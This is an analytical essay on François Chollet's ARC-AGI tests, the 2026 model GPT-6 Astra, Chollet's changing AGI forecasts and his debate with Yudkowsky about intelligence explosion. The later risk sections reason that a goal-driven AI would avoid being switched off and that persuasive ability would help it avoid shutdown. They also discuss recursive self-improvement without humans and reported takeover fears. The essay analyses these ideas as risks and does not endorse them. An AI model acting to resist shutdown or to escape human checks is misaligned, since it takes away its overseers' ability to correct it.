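At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets this as a claim about how people will look back on 2026, not that Astra had passed a test. Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or spiritual concept, which supports that reading. But he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived.

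AGI Society objected that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Chollet at least has a definition that people can argue with, so it is odd to accuse him of moving the goalposts on behalf of people who never set any criteria.

Knoop responded that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported. Results from other tests support his caution. Astra's large improvement in learning unfamiliar games evidently didn't make it better at everything. It scored eight times as high as its predecessor on ARC Prize's standard harness, but TNW noted that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society lists, include 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work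 at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Gary Marcus took the result as support for his own view. In December 2025 he had called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Nine months later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. By this he meant explicit descriptions of objects and rules, like the shorthand Astra wrote for each game. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine such symbols with neural networks.

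Astra's notes suggest that explicit symbols help. They are much weaker evidence that a neural network needs a separate symbolic component, because Astra wrote them itself, as text, in a setup that gave it no code to run. Marcus also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, so it is too early for either side to claim that its design proves them right. Chollet did something similar in 2024 when he counted test-time training as program synthesis.

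Marcus was more cautious about AGI itself. He called his view very tentative and said the key question was how robust Astra's world models were. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Chollet and Knoop had been saying something similar since the previous winter.

Marcus also has a standard that doesn't change with each new model. On 30 December 2024 he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they would count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's result comes close to this, though ARC Prize's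 games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Others include writing a book of Pulitzer quality and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In September Marcus believed no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

A fixed list of tasks avoids the charge of moving goalposts, but judges could argue for years about what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber". A participant in the thread also pointed out that nobody measures human intelligence with tasks like these.

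### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. According to Bauschard, Knoop had already named invention as the main remaining gap when Astra came out. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game and find a way to win, but people made the game and decided what counts as winning.

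Invention is much harder to test than puzzle-solving. A computer can check whether a player has finished a level, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and worth having. If the designers already know the answer, they are testing whether a model can rediscover it, which may be too easy. Case and Danger's search program, which has no neural network, rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business in sparse and noisy data. But someone had already decided what to measure, which is often the inventive part. In September ARC Prize was still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

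Bauschard describes a stricter test that Demis Hassabis has proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Graders could then check its work against a theory that was not in its training data. But the developers would have to keep every later text out of that data and find enough early material to train a capable model.

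The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to say that AI can't invent. They include OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks AI can work through such problems "exhaustively" with the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. AGI Society adds that a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof is better evidence of what AI could do in 2026 than of what Astra could do.

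"Exhaustively" can't be literally true, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 symbols, and proofs of famous problems are far longer than 1,000 symbols. A system that finds such a proof must be very good at choosing which ideas to pursue, just as o3 must have been good at choosing rules for grid puzzles.

The better argument for an invention gap is that people posed these problems and supplied the concepts needed to state them. On Hacker News, auntienomen wrote that AI had found counterexamples and proved theorems but had produced nothing comparable to a new definition. The distinction is real, but it is a demanding standard. Andrew Wiles won the highest honours in mathematics for proving a statement Pierre de Fermat wrote down in the seventeenth century, and nobody thinks less of the proof because Fermat posed the problem.

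Progress hasn't followed the order of Chollet's tests, either. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops such that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, every edge lies on the outlines of exactly two faces. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol was weaker at simple games than at a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A model could therefore do well on some tests of invention while failing at things most people find easy.

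Whether ARC-AGI-4 moves the goalposts will depend on how ordinary people do on it, since Chollet's rule from December 2024 concerns tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. The test could meet that standard by requiring small inventions that most people can manage, such as making up a good game from a few odd pieces. But most people never have a new scientific idea, so a test that required one would go beyond Chollet's rule. He could defend such a test with the definition of AGI as the ability to learn any skill "a human" can, if that includes the most gifted humans. That standard would be much higher than the one he gave when o3 came out, and the critics would be right that he had moved the goalposts.

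## How Chollet's forecasts of AGI moved

Before o3, Chollet thought AGI was about ten years away. In August 2025 he cut that to about five years, and in March 2026 he expected AGI in 2030 or the early 2030s. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, he wrote that progress had been faster than he anticipated, but he gave no new date.

### The dates

A forecast of "ten years" means a different year each time someone repeats it, so the table converts Chollet's forecasts to calendar years.

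| When he made it | Forecast | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before o3 | About ten years | About 2034 |
| August 2025 | About five years | About 2030 |
| March 2026 | Around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7 | 2030 or the early 2030s |
| September 2026 | No new date | None |

Between 2024 and August 2025, Chollet's estimate of the time remaining until AGI halved, from about ten years to about five. Because roughly a year had passed, the forecast date moved only about four years earlier. That figure is imprecise because "about ten years" might mean eight or twelve, so the real shift could easily have been two years or six.

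Chollet gave the March 2026 forecast in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode from the startup investor Y Combinator. Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, a machine-written summary of the interview, gives two conflicting versions of the forecast. It first reports that Chollet predicts AGI "by 2030", but later that he said AGI could arrive "as early as 2030". 2030 is the latest date in the first version and the earliest in the second.

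ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. At roughly one new test a year, ARC-AGI-6 would come out in early 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in early 2030. This schedule gives a little support to a forecast of AGI around 2030, with some room for delay.

Chollet's forecast date for AGI hardly changed between August 2025 and March 2026, and if it did, it probably moved later. This is a little surprising, because the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to over 50% during 2025. According to Summify, he thought models had beaten the test through reinforcement learning and automatic checking rather than greater fluid intelligence. Coding agents improve in much the same way, by running their programs against tests. Models could become more useful this way without becoming smarter in his sense, so he had no reason to predict AGI any sooner.

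### Why he shortened the forecast in 2025

Chollet announced the five-year forecast in a discussion with Dwarkesh Patel. The Vox newsletter Future Perfect reported that his timelines had shortened because researchers had made big progress on what he considered the main obstacles to AGI. Its example of an obstacle was models' weakness at "recalling and applying things they learned before".

Taken literally, that is an odd reason for Chollet to give, because he had always said that language models were excellent at recalling what they had learned. He thought they lacked the ability to recombine it for a problem they had not seen. The newsletter probably used "applying" to mean this kind of recombination.

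His other statements from that year support this reading. In the talk covered in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he again pointed to the shift to test-time adaptation and complained that the pursuit of ever-larger models had blurred the line between memorized skill and general intelligence. In December, Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of his NeurIPS conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

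Chollet shortened his forecast without accepting the usual argument for short forecasts. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four things would keep improving models: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and the software that lets models act as agents. Chollet reached a similar date but maintained that pretraining had stopped helping with fluid intelligence. Citing his 2030 forecast as support for scaling therefore misrepresents his view, although companies also scale up reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

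In his first reaction to o3, the December 2024 statement that Willison quoted, Chollet told readers to update their intuitions about AI, but he gave no date and didn't say by how many years to update. Two months earlier, he had written that AGI would still be a very long way off even after someone built a machine that could model new situations. Ten years might count as a very long way off in a field that moves this fast, but five probably wouldn't.

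### The forecast for ARC-AGI-3

Chollet also forecast when models would saturate his own test, ARC-AGI-3, which is much easier to check than a forecast of AGI. In February 2026, before the test launched, he wrote that he expected it to happen in "about one year". Asked again at the launch in March, he gave the same answer and added that it depended on how much companies targeted the test.

According to a passage from a March Fast Company interview that Yuli Ban reproduced in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2. He called this "preemptive brute forcing" and expected the same to happen with the third test, though he thought it would be harder and cost more.

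Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred settings on 3 September. Chollet then wrote that the progress it represented had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people. Instead of twelve months, Astra took a little under seven counting from the February post, or a little over five counting from the launch, so "about 2x faster" is a fair description either way.

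In the Hacker News discussion where intenex had called Astra AGI, several people doubted that this meant much. One dismissed the forecast as an off-hand comment, and z7 replied by quoting the February post, which shows that Chollet did not invent the forecast afterwards. Another asked whether six months was so different from a year, arguing that surprises in forecasting usually involve errors of a factor of ten or more. A third pointed out that companies were also using far more computation than before.

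Chollet's forecast for one test was wrong by half a year, which would be weak evidence on its own. But he had made a similar mistake about ARC-AGI-1, which o3 beat well before he expected, though he correctly predicted that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2.

Many other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months.

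Chollet's miss is harder to judge than it looks, partly because his forecast allowed for the test being beaten early if a company targeted it. If OpenAI trained Astra heavily on similar games, that partly explains the early result, but outsiders don't know whether it did. Chollet could have used this condition to excuse his forecast, but in the September post he described the result as progress and said he had been too slow.

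Whether the forecast was wrong also depends on which score counts. In February Chollet was writing about models with a "minimal harness", and ARC Prize's official scores then came only from its standard harness. No model had saturated the test on that harness by December. Under the terms in force when he made it, the forecast runs until early 2027 and could still turn out to be about right. Chollet was reasonable to count the provider-adapter score, but he judged himself more harshly than his original wording required.

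### Did he halve his AGI forecast in September?

Chollet wrote in a post that one test had fallen twice as fast as he expected. The passage people quoted does not mention AGI, and the post doesn't support the claim in some machine-written summaries that he halved his AGI timeline after Astra.

News coverage made part of the same claim. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese retelling of an article in The Decoder, says that Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward. It gives neither the old date nor the new one, and it cites only his words about speed. He probably thinks AGI is closer than he did in March, but nobody can give a year for his new forecast.

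ARC Prize doesn't give a year for AGI either. Its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Chollet had described o3 in nearly the same terms in December 2024, and by the following August he had cut about four years from his forecast. As of December 2026, there is no dated forecast showing another large cut after Astra.

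Astra's result should raise one's estimate of the speed of progress somewhat, but it can't justify halving the time left until AGI. In March 2026 there were about four years left until 2030, so halving that time would put AGI around the spring of 2028. This assumes that the speed of progress on one set of small games carries over to everything else between current models and AGI. Chollet expected three or four more generations of tests before AGI, and ARC Prize hasn't yet worked out how to test for invention, which it considers the main remaining gap. Models may get through the next tests just as quickly, or they may get stuck on one of them.

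### Whether the date follows from the criticism

Chollet's forecast of AGI by 2030 doesn't follow from his claim that language models can't become AGI just by growing. The forecast also assumes that another method will supply what they lack, and that researchers will have it working within about five years. He favours program synthesis, which his company Ndea exists to develop.

The record of other critics gives some reason for doubt. Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Richard Sutton are all prominent researchers who think that language models fall short. LeCun would replace them with energy-based models, which learn to score how well things fit together. Hawkins wants to copy the structure of the brain's cortex, and Sutton puts his hopes in reinforcement learning. Each has suggested that his own approach could get there fairly soon, though LeCun added that five to ten years would require everything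 to go to plan, which it almost certainly would not. If only one of these four approaches is the key to AGI, at least three of the four men are wrong about theirs, and on average they shouldn't be more than 25% confident. (The answer could also be a combination, in which case they might all be partly right.)

Ndea's plan is also at an early stage. An ordinary neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the network's error. Ndea wants to learn short symbolic programs instead. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, its system would ideally learn the rule "double it and add one", which needs only three examples and works for any number. This follows the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest model that explains the data is the most likely to generalize.

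Gradient descent can't find such a rule in the usual way, because a program has no numbers to nudge in the right direction. Changing "double" to "square" alters the output abruptly, and the size of the error may not help much in choosing the next change to try. Chollet is looking for a replacement, which he calls "symbolic descent". According to Summify, he thinks it would need much less data than deep learning and run more efficiently.

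He also suggested in the Lightcone interview that AGI might turn out to be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. A short program can still take a very long time to find, so its length doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but people had watched the planets for thousands of years before anyone wrote it down.

Chollet's best defence is that his forecast doesn't depend on his company, Ndea. According to Summify, he gave its approach only about a 10 to 15% chance of success. If he puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, Ndea can account for at most 15 of those percentage points, even if its success would guarantee AGI. The other 35 or more must come from elsewhere. He seems to believe there are several possible routes. He said that genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection, or neglected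 research from the 1970s and 1980s might produce comparable breakthroughs if they received as much money as language models do.

He had also softened his criticism of the main approach to AGI. In June 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. By March 2026 he accepted that scaling deep learning was producing real progress, but objected that it was far from optimal. An inefficient approach could still lead to AGI, especially with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it.

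The weakness of this defence is that the 10 to 15% applies to Ndea's particular version of program synthesis. Chollet has also said he believes the big laboratories are working on program synthesis, and he counts chains of thought as a form of it, so his forecast could depend on the general method even if it doesn't depend on his company. But financial interest is a poor explanation for his faith in the method, because he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, before he founded Ndea, that program search was the approach doing well on ARC.

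There is a further reply, which I think is the stronger one, because it connects the forecast to the criticism directly.

Chollet had never said that AGI was impossible, only that language models lacked the ability to adapt to new problems. Because he had named this as the main obstacle, it made sense for him to shorten his forecast when o3, which he praised, showed that ability. Suppose he had thought in 2024 that building systems that adapt would take five years and the rest would take five more. Once o3 could adapt, only the second five years would remain. Chollet hasn't published such a breakdown, so these numbers are only an illustration.

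The shorthand Astra wrote for each game strengthens this reply because it resembles the short explanatory models that Ndea wants to build. If commercial models are starting to write such explanations as ordinary text, developers may be able to reach AGI without waiting for symbolic descent.

The criticism explains why Chollet's forecast became shorter, but not why five years remained instead of three or fifteen. His own writing makes the figure look doubtful, because only two months before he forecast AGI in roughly four years, he and his colleagues had said that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas. The timing of such ideas is hard to predict, so a forecast that depends on them should give a wide range of years and some probabilities, which Chollet has not done.

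## Chollet's views on AI risk before and after o3

Many people who expect AGI within a few years also fear that humans could lose control of it. Since August 2025, Chollet has expected AGI around 2030, but most of his known statements about its dangers predate o3. In 2017 he argued that AI would not be able to improve itself explosively, and in 2018 he wrote that he worried more about companies and governments using AI to manipulate people. He is not known to have said publicly whether o3 or later models changed his mind on either point.

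His work has since moved closer to the subject. His company, Ndea, aims to build AI that improves itself, and ARC Prize is looking for ways to test for that ability.

### The essay of 2017

In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, and the latest version would soon far exceed human abilities. Chollet argued against this idea in an essay he first called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility", which is a weaker claim.

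Chollet thought that people who expected an intelligence explosion pictured intelligence as a brain in a jar. In his view, intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise a whole factory's output. He added that many systems, including science, already improve themselves, and that growing friction keeps their progress roughly linear.

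Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He is one of the best-known people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He went through the essay passage by passage to show that Chollet hadn't ruled out an intelligence explosion. This is much easier than proving that one will happen, which he did not try to do.

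### Coin tosses and octopuses

Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

Coin tosses show why the theorem is true. Three tosses can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight are equally likely, no method can use the first two tosses to predict the third better than a guess would.

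Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it matters, because the real world contains patterns. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is probably biased. He used a formula called Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails:

chance of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a 5/6 chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. The rule starts with no knowledge of any particular coin but can learn the bias of each one. A rule that always answers "73%" does well only on coins with that bias. People are more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person soon predicts each toss correctly.

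One system can be more general than another even if none could cope with every imaginable world. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is easier to defend on this point because it measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks. But once he defined AGI as matching people over the human range of tasks, the theorem gave him no reason to think that an AI couldn't surpass them within that range.

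Chollet also asked what would happen to a human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is adapted to hands that grab and eyes that move with the head, and he doubted it would survive more than a few days. He pointed out that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never fully acquire language.

Yudkowsky answered that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly planes. As for the children, he argued that human ancestors always grew up among other people, so evolution did not select for a brain that could develop alone, which is little evidence about what an engineer could build. He also objected that Chollet had shown only that an intelligent system needs some experience of its surroundings, not whether it needs three days or three decades of it.

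This last objection is a good one, and it fits the results of GPT-6 Astra, which learned ARC-AGI-3's games with less experience than people needed.

### Geniuses and civilization

Chollet argued that what people achieve depends on more than their brains. Otherwise, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, or at least solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable, and most of them don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few words, no books and little chance to use the gift. Chollet concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

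Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky's own, better answer was that even Einstein's brain was much like everyone else's, not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster, so differences between people don't show how far intelligence can go. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to conclude that humans can't.

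Chollet also argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because it takes a whole civilization, with its books, computers and billions of brains. By this reasoning, an AI would be no more able than a person to design its own successor.

In reply, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything human players had worked out and passed on. To illustrate that talking is a slow way to combine brains, he also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters.

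These examples refute any general rule that one agent can't outdo a civilization, but they don't show that AI research resembles a board game. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately, whereas a researcher may need thousands of chips and several weeks to test a new idea for training a large model.

### How fast research gets harder

Chollet's friction argument, which doesn't depend on any view of brains, is that as a system improves itself, some other part of it becomes a bottleneck, or opponents push back. His examples included robots that manufacture better robots, empires that use their conquests to conquer more, and investors who reinvest their profits. He thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields, and larger groups have more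 trouble communicating.

Yudkowsky said that the world economy's exponential growth refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science but attributed it to bureaucracy and human limitations. Every newborn has to learn from scratch, for example, while knowledge can be copied between computers. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster. They would still have to wait for their computers, so progress might speed up only 50 times, but he thought that would be plenty. He also argued that feedback loops can be fast even if the economy's is slow, citing nuclear explosions as an example.

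A simple model shows what they disagreed about. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability doubles its research speed, but each successive doubling takes more work. The first doubling takes a year.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years | Linear progress |
| Twice as much | 1 year each | Exponential progress |
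| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months | Explosion |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, so ability would rise very quickly until it hit a physical limit.

Chollet believed the top row describes the world, and Yudkowsky thought something like the bottom row was possible. The world economy is a fair counterexample to the top row, but growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion. Neither man had measured how quickly AI research gets harder, and that rate could change as AI takes over more of the work.

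### Manipulation through recommendations

Chollet was skeptical of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he still worried about AI. In 2018 he published another essay, "What worries me about AI". In *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shivar summarises its main point as a warning about how companies and governments will use AI, not about AI itself.

A recommendation system decides what each person sees on a social network and records how that person reacts. If its owner wants to change opinions, the system can adjust what it shows, measure the effect and adjust again. Chollet listed several weaknesses in the human mind that make this easier. One was "identity reinforcement", which links a view to a group the target already identifies with. For example, a keen cyclist might see posts against a new tax mainly from other cyclists and come to oppose it without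 reading a serious argument.

*Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a commentary from May 2018, explains Chollet's remedy, which was to let people control the algorithms. A user could then tell a newsfeed to help them learn Spanish instead of keeping them on the site for as long as possible. His website still lists "steerable recommendation engines" among his interests.

Chollet was particularly hard on Facebook. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google* quotes him calling its newsfeed "opaque" and accusing the company of large-scale experiments in manipulating moods and opinions. He was then working at Google, whose YouTube also depends heavily on recommendations. His criticism may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge of which company deserved it most.

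In September 2019 he discussed the intelligence explosion again with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the interview, he still thought the idea oversimplified intelligence and ignored bottlenecks.

Chollet's concern about manipulation holds up well because it never required AGI. Better models make it more serious, since a system that can hold a conversation can tailor its arguments to each listener instead of choosing among existing posts. The concern is also more closely connected to the fear of losing control than his two essays might suggest, because the ability to persuade people would help an AI avoid being switched off.

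### Intelligence without goals

Existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, did not come up in Chollet's long interview with Patel in June 2024, but his description of intelligence bears on it. He compared intelligence to the method a computer game uses to find a route across a partly hidden map, except that the map consists of possible future situations. "Once you set a goal," he said, "it will tell you how to get there optimally."

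In this view, intelligence is a tool, and its user supplies the goal. An AI could be extremely intelligent and still not want to do anything.

That is partly a matter of definition. The physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Chollet later the same month and introduced the episode by asking whether ChatGPT or a three-year-old is more intelligent. The answer depends on what one means by "intelligent", according to Preposterous Universe's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024). If intelligence means finding ways to reach a given goal, then goals are separate from intelligence by definition, but the definition doesn't make a finished AI system any safer.

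People who worry about AI usually agree that intelligence and goals are separate, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. It is one reason they worry, because it implies that greater intelligence won't automatically bring better goals.

Chollet's map of possible future situations illustrates the problem. If a person gives an AI a destination on the map, no route leads there from a situation in which somebody has switched the AI off. A good route-finder will therefore avoid that situation unless its goal includes a reason not to, even if it has no survival instinct and no goal beyond the one it received.

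Chollet could answer that a system that finds a route can show it to a person, who decides whether to take it. On this view, the danger begins only when developers let the system act by itself. This is sensible advice for developers, but it is little comfort if they ignore it. Companies have been building agents that act by themselves because customers find them useful.

Chollet's own test has also moved in this direction. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether players can set a goal for themselves, so his foundation now treats choosing a goal as part of intelligence, whereas his route-finder received its goal from outside. The players are working out how to win somebody else's game, though, which is not the same as wanting something for oneself.

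In the Patel interview Chollet also said that the prize was meant to accelerate progress towards AGI, and he complained that OpenAI had delayed that progress. Someone who considered AGI a grave danger would probably have welcomed a delay. This is only indirect evidence, though, since a person can also want more open research because they believe it is safer than secret research.

Some readers concluded from the interview that if language models could not lead to AGI, people should worry less about AI risk. In the forum discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a participant pointed out that many people had argued for work on the risk before language models were important. Chollet's criticism of language models was at most an argument that there was more time to prepare for AGI, not a good argument that AGI would be safe. He has since shortened his estimate of that time considerably.

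### What he has said since o3

Chollet's post on o3 in December 2024 warned readers about jobs and capabilities but did not discuss losing control of AI.

In the Lightcone interview in March 2026, Chollet said it was too late to stop AI progress. Someone could make this prediction whether or not they wanted progress to stop, and whether they thought AI was very safe or very dangerous. The prediction could also be true even if governments could usefully slow AI down, which is easier than stopping it.

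He also discussed Ndea's plans in that interview. According to Summify, the company prioritizes recursive self-improvement and wants to remove people from the process of continuous improvement. This closely resembles the process whose explosive version he had called implausible in 2017.

A milder reading is that the system would only improve with experience. The Decoder describes a system that keeps a library of useful pieces of programs. Each time it solves a problem, it may discover a new piece that it can use on later problems. To start an intelligence explosion, it would also have to improve how it learns. Summify's wording suggests that Ndea wants to go that far, but a machine-written summary is weak evidence of a company's plans.

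ARC Prize's September 2026 post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, treats recursive self-improvement as something worth measuring but does not predict an explosion.

In August, Booth (2026) reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were racing to automate AI research. On 8 September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected models to soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. Later that month, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that prominent AI researchers considered the world unprepared for a rapid intelligence explosion. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy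 "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

In November, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Patel, who had argued with Chollet about language models two years earlier, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

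Neither Chollet nor ARC Prize appears to have publicly supported or opposed these calls to slow or pause AI.

### Which arguments depended on weak models

Some of Chollet's reasons for skepticism about an intelligence explosion or an AI with dangerous goals assumed that AI systems were weak, but others would apply to a system of any strength.

| Claim | Did it depend on weak models? | What has happened since |
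|---|---|---|
| All known AI is highly specialised (2017) | Yes | One model can write code, prove theorems and learn new games |
| Superhuman AI will take centuries of collective work (2017) | Yes | Chollet expects AGI around 2030 |
| Machine-written papers will slow science down (2024) | Yes | AI has solved famous problems in mathematics |
| Intelligence needs a body and a culture (2017) | Partly | Models without bodies have learned a great deal from human culture |
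| Self-improvement meets growing friction (2017) | No | Still in dispute |
| Intelligence doesn't supply its own goals (2024) | No | Still true in principle, but more systems now act by themselves |

o3 alone did not overturn the first three claims. It solved grid puzzles, which is a long way from doing science. It did weaken the assumption behind them, that AI could only repeat what it had learned, and later models did the rest.

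Chollet's 2017 claim that superhuman AIs would be "developed collectively over centuries" has held up worst. AGI in his sense only has to match people, so he could still expect superhuman AI to come much later. But a machine that could learn any skill as efficiently as a person, run continuously and operate as many copies would already be superhuman in important ways.

On 12 May 2024, Chollet said that using language models to produce 100 times more "low-signal, high-noise papers" would slow science down, a remark Willison reproduces. He was talking about publishing, not AI risk. He may well have been right about bad papers, but the remark doesn't apply to a model that produces good ones.

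Chollet was right that intelligence depends on culture, a store of knowledge outside the brain, and language models are evidence for this because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But an AI, unlike a person raised in the jungle, can start with much of what civilization has written down, so dependence on culture is a weak reason to expect AI to remain at a human level.

### Whether he should reconsider

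Stronger models did not directly undercut two of Chollet's claims, the one about friction and the one about the separation of goals from intelligence. His recent work gives him some reason to reconsider both.

In 2017 Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If that were true, a company would have little reason to try to take people out of that process. Ndea's plan, at least as Summify describes it, assumes that human researchers slow the work down and that a machine could do their part faster. Chollet has also twice underestimated how quickly models would beat his tests. Those errors concern puzzles and games, but they should make him less confident in any argument that progress will stay slow.

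However, Chollet never denied that systems can improve themselves. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that such systems are everywhere and denied only that their improvement is explosive. A company can pursue self-improvement, and a foundation can test for it, while expecting each gain to be harder than the last. ARC Prize might even find that self-improvement meets as much friction as Chollet thought.

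Chollet's puzzles also don't measure friction, such as how long AI researchers, human or artificial, must wait for new chips, or how many experiments they need before they find another improvement. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn small games quickly. Chollet could accept every result on his three tests and still put AI research in the top row of the table of doublings.

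On balance, Chollet has good grounds to withdraw his claim that brains were never a bottleneck, but not to accept that an intelligence explosion is coming. Progress could be faster than linear without being explosive. If self-improving AI made research five times faster and then levelled off, he would be right that there was no explosion, but governments would still have far less time to react.

The separation of goals from intelligence would be less reassuring if Ndea carried out its plan to take people out of the improvement loop. A tool is safest when a person sets its goal and checks its work. People could still choose the original goal, but they would have fewer chances to notice that a later version was pursuing something slightly different. Chollet may have a plan for this, but no public account of one has surfaced.

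A good test could help show whether friction slows recursive self-improvement. The testers might give a model a fixed number of chips and a fixed set of data, and ask it to improve the program that trains a small model. They would then use the improved program to train the model that does the next round of research, and repeat. If the first round made training 20% more efficient, the second 10% and the third 5%, friction would be slowing the improvement. If the gains held steady or grew while the rounds became shorter, the result would count against Chollet's 2017 argument. Even then, it would cover only research that needs no new chips or data, and he could reasonably reply that he expected the bottlenecks to be in chips and data.
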